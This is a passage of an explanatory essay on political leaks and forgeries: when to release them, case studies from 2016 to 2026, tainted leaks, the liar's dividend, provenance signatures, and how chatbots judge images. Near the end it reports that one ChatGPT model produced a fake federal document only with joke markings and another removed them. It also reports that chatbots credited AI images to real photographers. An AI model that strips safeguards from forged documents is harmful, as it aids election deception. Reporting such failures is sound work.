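Before day 46, voters fully believe any scandal, because in equilibrium nobody releases a fake that early. A fake released on day 60 would have a 45% chance of escaping exposure until the vote. If it did, voters would be 75% sure that Orlow was unfit, so on average the fake would leave them 34% sure (45% of 75%). They would also be 34% sure if they heard nothing, because silence makes them somewhat more confident in her. Over the whole campaign, opponents release 63% of real scandals and only 28% of fake ones. The other real scandals don't reach them in time.

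If Orlow's opponents released a real scandal on day 80 instead of day 40, voters would give it even odds of being true instead of being certain of it. So, contrary to popular belief, a bombshell in this case works better earlier than just before the vote, at least if the material would stand up to scrutiny.

The leaker in Orlow's race still waits from March until nine days before the vote, perhaps for good reasons that the model leaves out. The model assumes that the voter never forgets, but much of a message's effect on real voters fades within weeks. The candidate in the model also can't turn the story into one about theft.

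The answer also depends heavily on how quickly people can check the material. If scrutiny would expose a fake within five days on average, the same formulas imply that voters would fully trust anything released more than about six days before the vote. A leaker with a real and easily checked scandal could then wait until the last ten days and reach voters while the story was fresh, without losing credibility. Checking whether Orlow wrote the email might take an afternoon, but checking whether it is typical of her could take much longer, which helps a leaker who has picked it to mislead.

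The model assumes that voters reason carefully about a leaker's motives, and many probably don't. If they trust a late scandal as much as an early one, last-minute fakes work better than the table suggests. The model also leaves out newspapers, so nobody between the leaker and the voter can refuse to publish.

### Fifteen presidential scandals

Gratton and colleagues tested the theory using the political scientist Brendan Nyhan's record of when the Washington Post first mentioned each scandal about a US president. They looked at the first terms of the five presidents who ran for re-election between 1977 and 2008. They classed a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed wrongdoing by the president or people close to him, and as fake if a libel case succeeded or everyone involved was cleared.

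Most of the fake scandals came out in the last three months before the election, while the real ones were spread across the whole term. Holden's article *Vital Signs* (UNSW, 2020) gives as examples the October 1980 claim that Jimmy Carter's brother was a Libyan agent and the 1996 "Filegate" allegations that Bill Clinton's White House had improperly obtained FBI files on its opponents.

With only 15 scandals, the difference in timing over the whole term could be due to chance (p = 0.114). The pattern is much clearer in the last 60 weeks before an election (p = 0.003), but that test covers only ten scandals, and judging one or two of them differently as real or fake could change the result. The dates also don't prove that anyone held a story back, because campaigns may search harder for damaging stories, and find weaker ones, as a vote approaches.

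Gratton and colleagues found a similar pattern among companies going public. Those that later underperformed the market had tended to give investors less time between the announcement and the first day of trading. The sample had hundreds of companies, but the pattern matched the theory closely only when performance was measured over five years, not three.

An outsider usually can't tell who chose the date of a leak. The 2005 recording of Donald Trump talking crudely about women came out a month before the 2016 election, which looks like careful timing. The Washington Post says it got the unedited video only hours before publishing it, so if someone waited, it was probably the source.

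The right moment for a leak also depends on what else is in the news. Nyhan found that fewer presidential scandals appear when the news is already crowded. Reporters may have less time to investigate then, or editors may hold a scandal until readers are paying attention. A leaker who chooses a date months ahead can't know what else will be in the news that day.

### What editors will print

Leakers who rely on newspapers depend on editors' judgement, and editors have become more cautious. In 2016 journalists searched the emails stolen from Democrats so thoroughly that food writers covered the risotto recipe of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, according to CNN (2019). Most of the newsrooms CNN contacted three years later described no sweeping changes to their rules, but argued for publishing such material with care and context.

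A Washington Post story in the Anchorage Daily News (2024) describes how someone calling himself "Robert" offered American reporters internal Trump campaign documents in the summer of 2024, including a 271-page file on JD Vance's weaknesses as a running mate. Politico, the Post and the New York Times all received documents, and reporters confirmed that the Vance file was authentic, but none of the three published it. The file was a collection of public records and statements, and the Post's executive editor, Matt Murray, said it "didn't seem fresh or new enough". He also suspected a foreign government was involved, and the Trump campaign blamed Iran. Politico's first story came 19 days after its first contact with Robert and was about the possible hack, so the leaker lost control of both the timing and the subject of the coverage.

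Murray said the Post had no blanket ban on hacked material. A spokesperson said the Post considers authenticity, the source's motives and the public interest, according to Fortune (2024). Editors disagree about how much weight to give the source. At a panel in September 2024, Ben Smith of Semafor argued for an "incredibly strong presumption toward publishing" and said he would weigh the Iranian government's motives as he would any other source's. Jacob Weisberg, chair of the Committee to Protect Journalists, wanted more caution when a hostile power is trying to influence an election. *Received Hacked Info?* (Ethics & Journalism Initiative, 2024) also reports that Kathleen Carroll, who ran the Associated Press in 2016, was struck by how trivial many of that year's stories from the stolen emails now seemed.

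In *Hacked, Leaked, Reported*, Di Salvo (2026) interviewed journalists who regularly use hacked material, and considers the people who supply it harder to deal with than whistleblowers because their motives are often unclear.

Caution can also keep genuine information from voters. In 2020 many newsrooms hesitated to report on emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son because they feared the emails had been hacked. Nearly two years later the Washington Post confirmed that many of the emails were authentic and found no evidence of a hack. Columbia Journalism Review reports that after the Vance file, critics accused the press of a double standard for using the Clinton emails freely but holding back when Trump was the target.

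Refusals by large newsrooms don't stop a determined leaker for long. Richard Tofel, a former president of the investigative outlet ProPublica, predicted in August 2024 that the hackers would "move down the food chain" until someone published the material, or publish it themselves. The independent journalist Ken Klippenstein later published the Vance file in his own newsletter, according to Substack's *Journalists must be free to publish leaked documents*. But few voters read any one newsletter, so a leaker whom the big outlets turn away loses much of the free distribution that makes leaking inexpensive.

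In Britain, clause 10 of the Editors' Code of Practice (2026) bars newspapers that have signed up to the press regulator IPSO from publishing intercepted emails or digital information accessed without consent. They can make an exception in the public interest, which includes exposing serious impropriety and contributing to a matter of public debate. The regulator also considers whether the material is already public or soon will be. This gives hackers an incentive to post everything online first, because newspapers can then more easily justify quoting it.

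### Silence before the vote

According to Gratton and colleagues, more than a third of the world's countries ban campaigning, or in some cases any mention of a candidate's name, for a day or more before an election. Such a ban could stop a newspaper from printing Orlow's email on the last day, but it would do less about an email printed nine days earlier. A leaker who knows the rules can also release her material just before the ban begins, so that the accusation is the last thing voters read.

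The ban can also protect whoever released a fake. If fakes normally take five days to expose, one released three days before the vote has a 45% chance of being exposed in time. If silence rules stop journalists from reporting on it while people can still share it on a messaging app, that chance falls to almost nothing. This is roughly what happened with the fake recording in Slovakia. A rule that kept new accusations out of the final days but let journalists keep investigating old ones would deal with this better, though it would also delay a genuine discovery until after the vote.

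## Have leaks changed political outcomes?

Leaks have ended careers and, in Austria in 2019, brought down a government. It is much less certain that a leak has ever changed the result of a national election. The most likely example is the 2016 American presidential election, when stolen Democratic emails came out in stages over the summer and autumn, and the margin was small enough that many different factors could have decided it.

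### The Democratic emails of 2016

In March 2016 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, began tricking senior Democrats into giving up their passwords. By April they were inside the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the party. They posted some of the stolen material under two invented names, Guccifer 2.0 and DCLeaks, but had a small audience. WikiLeaks, a website known for publishing secret documents, had a large audience. The Dispatch's *How Julian Assange Shaped the 2016 Election* (2024) quotes a June message in which WikiLeaks told Guccifer 2.0 that handing the material over would have "a much higher impact". In July WikiLeaks asked for anything on Hillary Clinton before the party's convention, because it expected her to win over the supporters of her defeated rival, Bernie Sanders, afterward.

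On 22 July, three days before the convention, WikiLeaks released more than 19,000 DNC emails. The committee was supposed to be neutral between the candidates, but in the emails its staff disparaged Sanders's campaign, and one official suggested getting somebody to ask about his religious beliefs. Two days later the committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, announced her resignation, and three more senior officials left in early August. Sanders had wanted her gone for months, so the emails may only have added to existing pressure on her, but she is very unlikely to have resigned on the eve of the convention without them. A few party leaders were able to remove her without involving voters, and they acted because they feared that his delegates would boo her on live television.

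The effect on votes is far harder to see. According to The Dispatch, surveys after the election found that 6% to 12% of Sanders's primary voters chose Donald Trump. Even 6% of his roughly 570,000 voters in Wisconsin would be about 34,000 people, more than Trump's margin of about 23,000 there. But supporters of a losing primary candidate often defect. In 2008, when no leak had provoked them, surveys found that a larger share of Clinton's primary voters, between 15% and 25%, backed the Republican, John McCain, against Barack Obama.

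The GRU had also taken the emails of John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman, in March. WikiLeaks started publishing them on 7 October, within about an hour of the news that Trump had been recorded boasting about grabbing women. It released 33 batches by the day before the election, roughly one a day. They included extracts from Clinton's paid speeches to banks, which she had refused to publish. In one she said politicians need both a public and a private position, and a debate moderator asked her about it on 9 October. In *Cyberwar* (2018), the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues that the leaks probably helped Trump win. She found that people who watched the later debates were more likely to think Clinton said one thing in public and another in private.

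Clinton's lead nevertheless grew to about seven points by the middle of October. The emails could still have hurt her, because the Trump recording came out at the same time. If the emails cut her lead by one point and the recording added three, her lead would still grow by two.

The Dispatch points to press coverage instead, citing researchers who counted about 65,000 sentences in mainstream outlets on Clinton's various email scandals and about 40,000 on all of Trump's scandals. But the Clinton count includes coverage of her use of a private server as secretary of state, which had nothing to do with the Russian hack. The same researchers found that the New York Times ran as many front-page stories about her emails in six days as it ran about policy in 69 days. Those six days appear to be the ones after the FBI director's letter of 28 October, so the figure is weak evidence about WikiLeaks.

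American intelligence agencies have never assessed whether Russia's 2016 influence campaign changed the outcome of the U.S. presidential election. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia and the U.S. Presidential Election* describes their January 2017 report, which expressed high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered the campaign and found no evidence that anyone had altered the emails on WikiLeaks.

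Nobody can settle the question, because an effect too small for any poll to detect could have decided a close state. Suppose the emails reached 60% of voters in Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.8 points, and half of those voters were not already on his side. By the formula for votes gained, a persuasion rate of about 1.3% would account for his whole margin if every voter he gained came from Clinton. That rate is less than half the low end of the original estimates for Fox News.

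### The FBI director's letter

On 28 October 2016, eleven days before the presidential election, FBI director James Comey wrote to congressional committees that agents had found emails that might be relevant to the closed investigation of Hillary Clinton's private server. A Republican committee chairman announced the letter on Twitter within minutes. On 6 November Comey wrote again to say that the new emails had not changed the FBI's conclusions.

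Comey signed the letter and sent it through a formal channel. Because it was an official disclosure and involved no theft, Clinton could not respond by talking about hackers, and editors did not have to decide whether a doubtful source deserved coverage. A leaker can rarely get that much attention or credibility, so the letter's effect is a rough upper limit on what a late accusation can do.

Nate Silver of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight made the best-known case that the Comey letter mattered, in *The Comey Letter Probably Cost Clinton the Election* (2017). Clinton led by 5.9 points in the site's forecast when the letter came out and by 2.9 a week later. Silver thought the letter had moved the margin by at least a point or so, and possibly three or four. One point would have been enough to change the result, since she lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than that.

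The main American association of pollsters was less convinced. Its *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the U.S.* (2017) found that Clinton's slide began around 24 or 25 October, so the letter came in the middle of it. The letter might have immediately lowered her support by about two points, but it seems to have recovered somewhat in the final days. A New York Times poll of Florida, finished the day before the letter, already had Trump four points ahead.

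Wisconsin's exit poll suggests a late shift. About one voter in seven there decided in the last week, and they favoured Trump by about 30 points. The letter could explain this, but so could Republicans who had disliked Trump all year and returned to their party when they had to choose. Some of the movement in the national polls may have come from embarrassed Democrats who stopped answering pollsters, as seems to have happened after campaign events in 2012.

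If Clinton lost two points because of the letter and won part of that back, her remaining loss on election day was between zero and two points, a range that includes the 0.8 points she needed. The case that the letter decided the election is stronger than the case for the stolen emails, because the polls moved when the letter came out and there was no competing scandal about Trump that day. But their effects can't be fully separated. By late October voters had heard about "Clinton's emails" from several sources, and many probably couldn't have said which emails were which.

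### Macron and the Trump campaign files

Hackers had less success in France the following year. On the evening of 5 May 2017, two days before the presidential run-off, someone posted several gigabytes of emails and documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Minutes before a legal ban on campaigning began at midnight, Macron's team announced that the files mixed genuine documents with fakes. The election commission asked the media not to publish the contents, and the main French newsrooms held back. Macron won by 66% to 34%, a few points better than the last polls had suggested. American prosecutors later charged GRU officers with the hack.

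In *The "Macron Leaks" Operation* (2019), Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer attributes much of the leak's failure to preparation. Macron's campaign had expected an attack and planted false documents for hackers to find, which made it easier to cast doubt on the whole collection. Vilmer also thinks the campaign was lucky, because the leakers left too little time for the story to spread.

Preparation probably helped, but the leak never had much chance of changing the result. Macron had about 62% in the last polls, so he would have lost only if nearly one in five of his supporters had switched to Marine Le Pen, his far-right opponent. The files don't seem to have contained anything damaging enough to cause that. In July, WikiLeaks published a searchable archive of more than 21,000 of the emails. Reporters then had plenty of time to read them, and no major scandal followed.

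Iran's theft of Trump campaign files in 2024 achieved almost nothing, even though the election was close. American newsrooms wouldn't publish the file on JD Vance. The hackers also emailed excerpts of stolen material to people connected with Joe Biden's campaign that summer, according to the FBI, which found no sign that anyone replied. When Ken Klippenstein published the Vance file in late September, X suspended his account and blocked links to the file. Meta and Google restricted it too. X said the file exposed private details about Vance, which was true, but its owner was also campaigning for Trump, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

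Gavin Wilde, a specialist in information warfare, wrote *The Misguided Emphasis on U.S. Political Campaign Hacks* (2024) a few weeks after the theft became public. He argues that the historical effect of such exposures is at best "fodder for speculation", because nobody can separate foreign interference from ordinary politics in a country where most voters have already made up their minds. He is right about votes, but his argument goes too far for other outcomes, since the DNC emails are clearly connected to the resignation of the committee's chair.

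### The video that ended a government

On 17 May 2019 *Der Spiegel* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published extracts from a video secretly filmed in a villa on Ibiza almost two years earlier. It showed Heinz-Christian Strache, the leader of Austria's far-right Freedom Party, suggesting to a woman posing as a Russian oligarch's niece that she could have public contracts in return for helping his party. By the time the video came out, Strache was vice-chancellor.

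Strache wanted the woman to buy into the *Kronen Zeitung*, Austria's biggest tabloid. He said that if the paper promoted his party in the weeks before the election, the party would get 34% of the vote instead of 27%. No known evidence supports his estimate of a seven-point gain.

He resigned the next day, and Chancellor Sebastian Kurz ended the coalition and called an election. The leak brought down the government on 27 May, ten days after it was published, when parliament removed Kurz in a vote of no confidence.

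Voters reacted more slowly. In the European election, nine days after the video appeared, the Freedom Party won 17.2%, 2.5 points less than at the previous European election. In the national election that September it fell to 16.2%, from 26% in 2017. Not all of that loss came from the video, because polls had put the party at around 20% before new allegations about Strache's expenses emerged in the last week of the campaign. The party had recovered by 2024, when it won 28.8% under another leader and finished first in a national parliamentary election for the first time.

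The video worked quickly because it showed Strache making the offer in his own voice, so he could deny little. It also gave one person, Kurz, both a reason and the power to act. His party gained six points in the September election. Something similar had happened in Peru in 2000, when a video of a bribe helped to end a presidency. In October 2016, the GRU had nobody like Kurz, because no one could dismiss a candidate and the outcome depended on millions of voters.

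### The AfD emails

In the most recent large case, hackers put 421,179 emails from the AfD online on 19 October 2026, and German media reported the leak widely the next day. HEIST's *AfD Leak* (2026), from a Berlin magazine, describes racist slurs, theories about Jewish world domination, discussions of whether to shoot refugees at the border and a Christmas card with a swastika. Many of these messages came from supporters, so they are weaker evidence about the party's leaders than they may appear.

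The most damaging find about a leader concerns donations to Alice Weidel's district office. In 2017 a Swiss company gave the office about €130,000 in instalments (DW, 2018), although German law forbids donations from foreigners outside the EU. When the payments became public in 2018, Weidel said she knew of the accusations against her only from the media, according to the Oman Observer's *German far-right leader attacks media over donations scandal*. Público's *Cientos de 'mails' expuestos de la ultraderechista alemana AfD revelan posibles irregularidades* (2026) reports that two public broadcasters searched the leaked emails and concluded that she may have known about the donations much earlier than she had admitted. The emails can embarrass her, but the legal case is closed and they probably can't get it reopened.

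The party responded cautiously. It confirmed that hackers had attacked one of its service providers (Hagen, *AfD-Mails geleaked*, 2026) and claimed to have spotted and stopped the attack quickly (ntv, *E-Mail-Konten der AfD gehackt*, 2026). A week later the leadership promised a full investigation of the theft. It did not comment on the Weidel emails, according to Rundschau Online's *Nach Hackerangriff*. The party also benefited from some confusion, because forged AfD emails were soon circulating alongside the real ones.

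Support for the AfD hardly moved. On 5 November the pollster Infratest put the party at 27% and the governing Christian Democrats at 20%, both unchanged from its previous monthly survey, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Infratest* (2026). Both figures were the same on 3 December, according to fuldainfo's *Infratest* (2026). Another pollster, Forsa, had the AfD at 26% and five points ahead on 1 December.

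One poll did show a sharp fall a few days after the leak, according to news.de's *Alice Weidel*. But by 10 November Forsa had the AfD extending its lead, and a survey for the broadcaster ZDF three days later showed the same. The dip may have been noise or a real effect that faded, or AfD supporters may have been less willing to talk to pollsters that week. The steady polls could also have missed small losses, because with 1,426 respondents, as in Infratest's December poll, the AfD's figure could be off by more than two points either way.

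A leak of this size might not change a party's support for at least two reasons. First, most Germans already believed what the emails showed or had already rejected it. In a November survey by the Allensbach institute, 49% of Germans called the AfD a serious danger and 60% called it radical, while its own supporters saw it very differently, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Allensbach* (2026). Most people whom a swastika on a Christmas card would put off were already not planning to vote for the party. Second, unhappy AfD voters had no attractive alternative. Only 11% of voters in the December Infratest poll were satisfied with the government, whereas Strache's voters in 2019 could move to a popular conservative chancellor.

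The hackers also chose an odd moment, if they wanted to influence an election. The AfD had come first in Saxony-Anhalt in early September, and Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern voted on 20 September. The last message in the mailbox of Alexander Gauland, the party's former leader, dates from 12 September, according to The Insider, so the hackers may have had the material before the 20 September votes. Perhaps they needed a month to summarise and sort it. According to one account, the hacker wanted to expose the party's "degeneracy and hypocrisy", which could be done at any time.

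An earlier leak about Weidel was much better timed. In September 2017, less than two weeks before a federal election, the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* published a racist email from 2013 and attributed it to her. She denied writing it, but the paper had an affidavit, according to IBTimes UK's *Germany 'overrun by Arabs, Sinti and Roma' claims top AfD figure*. The AfD was polling at about 9% and won 12.6%. The email may have cost the party votes that it gained back elsewhere, but it clearly didn't stop the party's rise.

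The 2026 leak could still hurt the AfD in other ways. It exposed the personal details of thousands of donors, which news.de's *AfD in Erklärungsnot* reports could cost the party millions. DeArment (2026), in *How Badly Will the AfD Email Hack Hurt the German Far Right?*, writes that the disclosures are also drawing new attention from Germany's domestic intelligence service. These consequences depend on officials and courts and would take months.

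### What a scandal costs at the ballot box

Research on scandals gives a better idea of how many votes a candidate usually loses than any single leak does. Peters and Welch (1980) studied US House candidates accused of corruption between 1968 and 1978, and found that they lost 6% to 11% of the vote they could otherwise have expected. Basinger (2013), in *Scandals and Congressional Elections in the Post-Watergate Era*, put the average loss for House members at about five points. Most members win by far more than that, so most who run again keep their seats, but a loss of that size would defeat Orlow, who leads by two points.

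These studies compare politicians who had scandals with politicians who didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Brazil offers a cleaner test. From 2003 its government audited the spending of small towns chosen by lottery and published the results. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compares mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt mayors whose audits came out afterwards. Where auditors found two violations, publication before the vote cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points, and by more where a local radio station could spread the news. This comes close to releasing true, damaging information at random. But these were official audits, not leaks, and voters in small towns may have had little other information about their mayors' honesty.

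Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) combined the results of many studies that told voters about corrupt politicians. Corruption reduced a politician's vote share by about 32 percentage points in surveys with hypothetical candidates, but by approximately zero in field experiments during real elections. People answering a survey know only what the researcher has told them and lose nothing by condemning a fictional politician. In a real election, they also care about the economy and the party, and they may throw away a leaflet about corruption without reading it. So a leak that horrifies people when a pollster describes it can still have little effect on how they vote.

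Several findings suggest that scandals have come to do less damage to politicians in the United States. *Do Scandals Matter?* (Rottinghaus, 2023) examines scandals since Watergate and finds that politicians have become more likely to survive them as the parties have polarised, though the pattern varies between offices. After a New York jury convicted Trump of 34 felonies in May 2024, his lead fell from three points to one among voters the New York Times had recently polled and then contacted again, but he still won the election in November.

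In early October 2025, *National Review* published text messages from 2022 in which Jay Jones, the Democratic candidate for attorney general of Virginia, had fantasised about shooting a Republican leader. Jones refused to quit and won about 53% of the vote, while the Democratic candidates for lieutenant governor and governor won about 56% and 58%. If the messages explain the whole gap, they lowered his share of the vote by three to five points. They probably explain less, because his opponent was the sitting attorney general and Jones had been running slightly behind the other two Democrats before the story broke. That is close to the older estimates, so the penalty hasn't disappeared, but Jones survived it because his party was winning easily.

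Polarisation protects politicians mainly when the only alternative is the other party. A Democrat disgusted by Jones had to vote for him anyway, help elect a Republican or leave that race blank. In a primary, the voter can choose another Democrat. Leaks should therefore do more harm in primaries and in countries with many parties, such as Austria, where a leak damaged Strache, but too few studies have compared these settings to estimate how much more.

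### The leaks nobody remembers

People who think leaks are powerful usually have in mind the Ibiza video or the DNC emails, which are famous because they had consequences. The Russian hackers who released the DNC emails also released the emails of Philip Breedlove, a former NATO commander, and Colin Powell, a former secretary of state, in 2016, and gave stolen files on Democratic candidates for the House to bloggers and local reporters. Few people remember these other leaks, and they rarely appear in arguments about what leaks can do. Leaks that no editor would print are even less likely to be remembered.

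Research on scandals has the same weakness. It covers only scandals that newspapers reported, leaving out the damaging files that reporters found boring. This makes the average leak look more effective than it is. But studies that measure only the votes of politicians who stood again miss the cases where the leak worked best, because many of the worst-hit politicians resign or retire before the next election. In Basinger's data, about two in five House members with a scandal did not return to the next Congress.

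Some successful leaks may never become public. If someone had privately shown Strache the video in 2018 and asked for a favour, he might have granted it without anyone else knowing. A fair count would follow every theft or secret recording to its result, but only the people who hold the material know how many there are.

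## What happens when leaks and fakes mix, and what does AI change about leaking?

On 21 October 2026, two days after hackers put the AfD's emails online, the Christian Democrat Bastian Schneider read what he took to be one of them to the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg. It seemed to show Andreas Keith, an AfD politician from another state, praising Adolf Hitler, but the archive contains no such email. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Baden-Württemberg* reports that the speech drew applause.

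Faktenfackel's *Apollo* (2026), a German fact-check of claims about the leak, describes three forgeries, each with the date and sender of a real message in the archive but different text. In his real email, Keith was answering a demand that the party expel another official, who had reportedly sent Hitler coded birthday greetings. A second forgery made Christer Cremer, the party's chairman in Cologne, appear to hold views he had opposed. In his real message, he supplied evidence against a colleague he wanted the party to expel.

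Schurter (2026) reported in *Nach AfD-Leak* that other politicians fell for the forgeries too. Johannes Wagner, a Green member of the national parliament, got 140,000 likes on Instagram for a post with the Cremer forgery. The Social Democrats in Leverkusen used the Keith forgery in a video, and their local leader later promised to withdraw it while doubts remained.

The forgers relied on the real leak to make their fakes believable. A screenshot of Keith praising Hitler would probably have met more suspicion on its own, but people knew that hackers had just published hundreds of thousands of genuine AfD emails, and hardly anyone had read them. The forgeries were also quick to expose, because anyone could search the archive. Junge Freiheit, a right-wing newspaper, went through all of it without finding the Keith email, and Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Im Internet kursierender Screenshot scheint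 nicht Teil des Leaks* also reported that the screenshot appeared not to be part of the leak.

The AfD then had a grievance of its own, and by 28 October it was demanding consequences for Schneider, according to Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung's *Ärger um mutmaßliche Fake-Zitate im Landtag* (2026). The right-wing site Apollo News called the forgeries a "great bluff" meant to get the party banned, but nobody has found evidence of that. Reporters couldn't trace who posted the screenshots first. The claim that AI produced them rests on one odd quotation mark, and a person could have typed them without AI.

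### Tainted leaks

In the AfD case, unknown people added fakes to someone else's leak. A leaker can also alter genuine documents before publishing them. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, named this a **tainted leak** in a 2017 report.

In October 2016 hackers tricked David Satter, an American journalist who had long criticised the Kremlin, into giving up his email password. Later that month CyberBerkut, a pro-Russian group, published documents from his account. One was a report on a project by Radio Liberty, a US government-funded broadcaster, to publish investigative articles about Russia. The leakers had cut references to Radio Liberty and added articles from elsewhere, so that Washington seemed to be paying for critical reporting across the Russian press. Russian state media presented the document as proof of a plot to start a revolution.

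Citizen Lab could show what had changed because Satter still had the original. It also examined altered documents from the Open Society Foundations, a network of charities that George Soros founded. DCLeaks, a website run by Russian military intelligence, had published unaltered copies, accidentally exposing the other leakers' changes.

A tainted leak needs little invention. The names, dates and most of the sentences check out, which makes readers more likely to trust the sentence that someone added. It is also awkward for the target to refute. If the leaker changes one line of the zoning email, Orlow can disprove the change by publishing her own copy, but then she has published an embarrassing email herself.

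Forgery is riskier for a leaker with strong genuine material, because one proven fake gives the target an excuse to dismiss the rest. Emmanuel Macron's campaign relied on this in 2017 when it planted false documents for hackers to steal. Leakers who have found nothing damaging lose much less if they are caught adding fakes.

Ken Paxton's campaign in Texas took a similar risk with true material. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* describes an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico delivered remarks that the real Talarico had made, some reworded or taken out of context. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own. The deepfake gave Talarico an easy way to disown even the accurate ones.

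### The liar's dividend

Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that he worries more about people dismissing genuine evidence as another deepfake than about AI-made media fooling them. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term **liar's dividend** for what a public figure gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

The gain grows with the number of fakes, even when the fakes are of other people. Suppose a hundred damaging recordings of politicians come out in a year and ninety are genuine. A voter who knows nothing else should be 90% confident that any one of them is genuine. If forgers then release eighty more fakes, that confidence should fall to 50%.

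*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarises five experiments that tested the idea on more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Participants read or watched a story about a real scandal, such as a politician from one of the main parties making offensive remarks about race or gender. Some then saw the politician claim that the story was misleading or a deepfake, and that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around. Others saw an apology, a denial that didn't mention misinformation, or no response.

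In one of the studies, 44% of those who read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also saw the false claim that the scandal was misinformation. So the claim removed about a quarter of the opposition. It presumably undid a larger share of the harm from the scandal itself, since some of the 44% would have opposed the politician anyway. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologising or staying silent, and it worked on supporters of the other party too. It did not reduce trust in the media.

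When people had watched the scandal on video, the same claim mostly made no detectable difference. This may be because viewers had seen and heard the politician themselves, while readers have to trust the reporter and so have more reason for doubt when told that reporters get things wrong. But few participants in 2020 had probably seen a convincing deepfake, and Schiff and colleagues' latest study suggested that such claims may work better as people learn about the technology. By 2026, in the Utah experiment on campaign videos, only half of those who watched a real video thought it was real, even though no politician had denied it. Video may already have lost the protection against such claims that it gave in the earlier experiments.

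These results probably overstate how much a denial helps in a campaign, where newspapers and opponents respond to it. Schiff and colleagues found some evidence that fact-checking can remove the benefit. Someone who stops opposing a politician in a survey may also have only become unsure.

Alice Weidel's response to the racist email that *Welt am Sonntag* published in 2017 shows how long such a denial can last. DW reports that a party spokesman, relying on her word, called the email a fake. She stopped making that claim several days later, but by then a good part of the short time between publication and the election had passed.

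Orlow could also call her email a forgery, since it is text. If the email reaches 60% of voters, 55% of them are not already on her rival's side, and it persuades 3% of that group, she loses about one voter in a hundred to him, which wipes out her two-point lead. If calling it a forgery wins back a quarter of those voters, she leads by half a point. But if the newspaper proves before the vote that she wrote it, she faces a second scandal for lying. A denial works best on the last day, so a leaker with a genuine document should leave enough time to prove it is real.

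### Gabon

Doubt can also hurt the person in the recording. In October 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke on a trip to Saudi Arabia, and for weeks the government said little about his condition. At New Year it released a video address to show that he was well. His face was stiff and he hardly blinked, and some of his opponents called the video a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a small group of soldiers seized the state radio station, and their leader said on air that the address had reinforced doubts about whether the president could do his job. Loyal troops ended the coup attempt within hours.

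The Washington Post reported a year later that forensic checks had found no sign of manipulation. A stroke could explain how he looked.

It isn't clear how much the deepfake theory mattered to the soldiers. They complained that the president was unfit to govern, and a genuine video of a very sick man supports that at least as well as a fake one. The government's secrecy had already made people suspicious, and deepfakes gave them another way to explain a strange video. The coup failed, and Bongo stayed in power until another coup removed him in August 2023. The case is weak evidence that suspicion can topple a president, but it shows that genuine footage may fail to reassure people who already think the government is hiding something.

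### Proving where a file came from

The technical answer to forgery and false denial is **provenance**, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was changed. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record to the file, and software can check whether anyone has altered the file since. AI companies can attach similar records to what their models generate, or hide a watermark in the picture or sound.

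Taking a screenshot removes the attached record, and many websites remove it when users upload files. Schiff and colleagues write that watermarks are not yet tamper-proof, and that people have to understand the labels and trust whoever issues them. A forger can also use software that attaches no record.

If provenance records become common, they could also make secret recordings harder to trust. Take the ninety genuine recordings and ninety forgeries again, and suppose that cameras sign 80% of the genuine ones and that forgers can't sign theirs. Voters can then trust the 72 signed recordings completely. Only 18 of the 108 unsigned ones are genuine, so a voter should be about 17% confident in any of those, compared with 50% when nobody signed anything. Someone who secretly films a politician may well remove the provenance record because it could identify the camera, so a video like the one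 from Ibiza would become harder to believe, even as official footage became easier to believe.

Emails have had something similar for years. To fight spam, many mail servers sign each message they send, and anyone with the original file can check that the server sent exactly that text. In 2022, experts working for the Washington Post used these signatures to confirm nearly 22,000 emails from the laptop of Joe Biden's son. A screenshot of an email has no signature, so the forged AfD emails could fool only people who didn't ask for the file. Even a valid signature doesn't show who wrote the message or whether other emails contradict it.

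### Asking a chatbot

Few voters will check a signature, but many will ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. In 2026 the Brennan Center tested how well chatbots answer that question. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, called them "uniformly bad" at it in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Some tied AI-made images to actual events or credited them to real photographers. Most couldn't recognise AI-made audio or video either, according to Ahmed.

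A California law that took effect on 2 August 2026 requires AI companies to put a digital label in the images their tools make, but it doesn't require a format that other companies' tools can read. Two months later, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots weren't checking for the labels. The exception was Google's Gemini, which read the labels, got better at spotting AI-generated images, and told users that a label was only one piece of information.

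Safeguards on image generators have barely improved. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*, reran the spring tests on six image generators in October and saw real improvement from only one company. Norden described a ChatGPT model that would make a fake federal document only with markings showing it was a joke, and another ChatGPT model that then removed the markings.

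The chatbots did much better with familiar falsehoods. They disputed every election conspiracy theory the researchers presented, even when pressed repeatedly, although half of their answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Those theories have circulated for years, and fact-checkers have written about them at length. On the day a leak or a forgery comes out, a chatbot has almost nothing to check it against. A nurse who asks about Orlow's email that morning will probably get a summary of the first news stories, including the denial.

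### Reading everything

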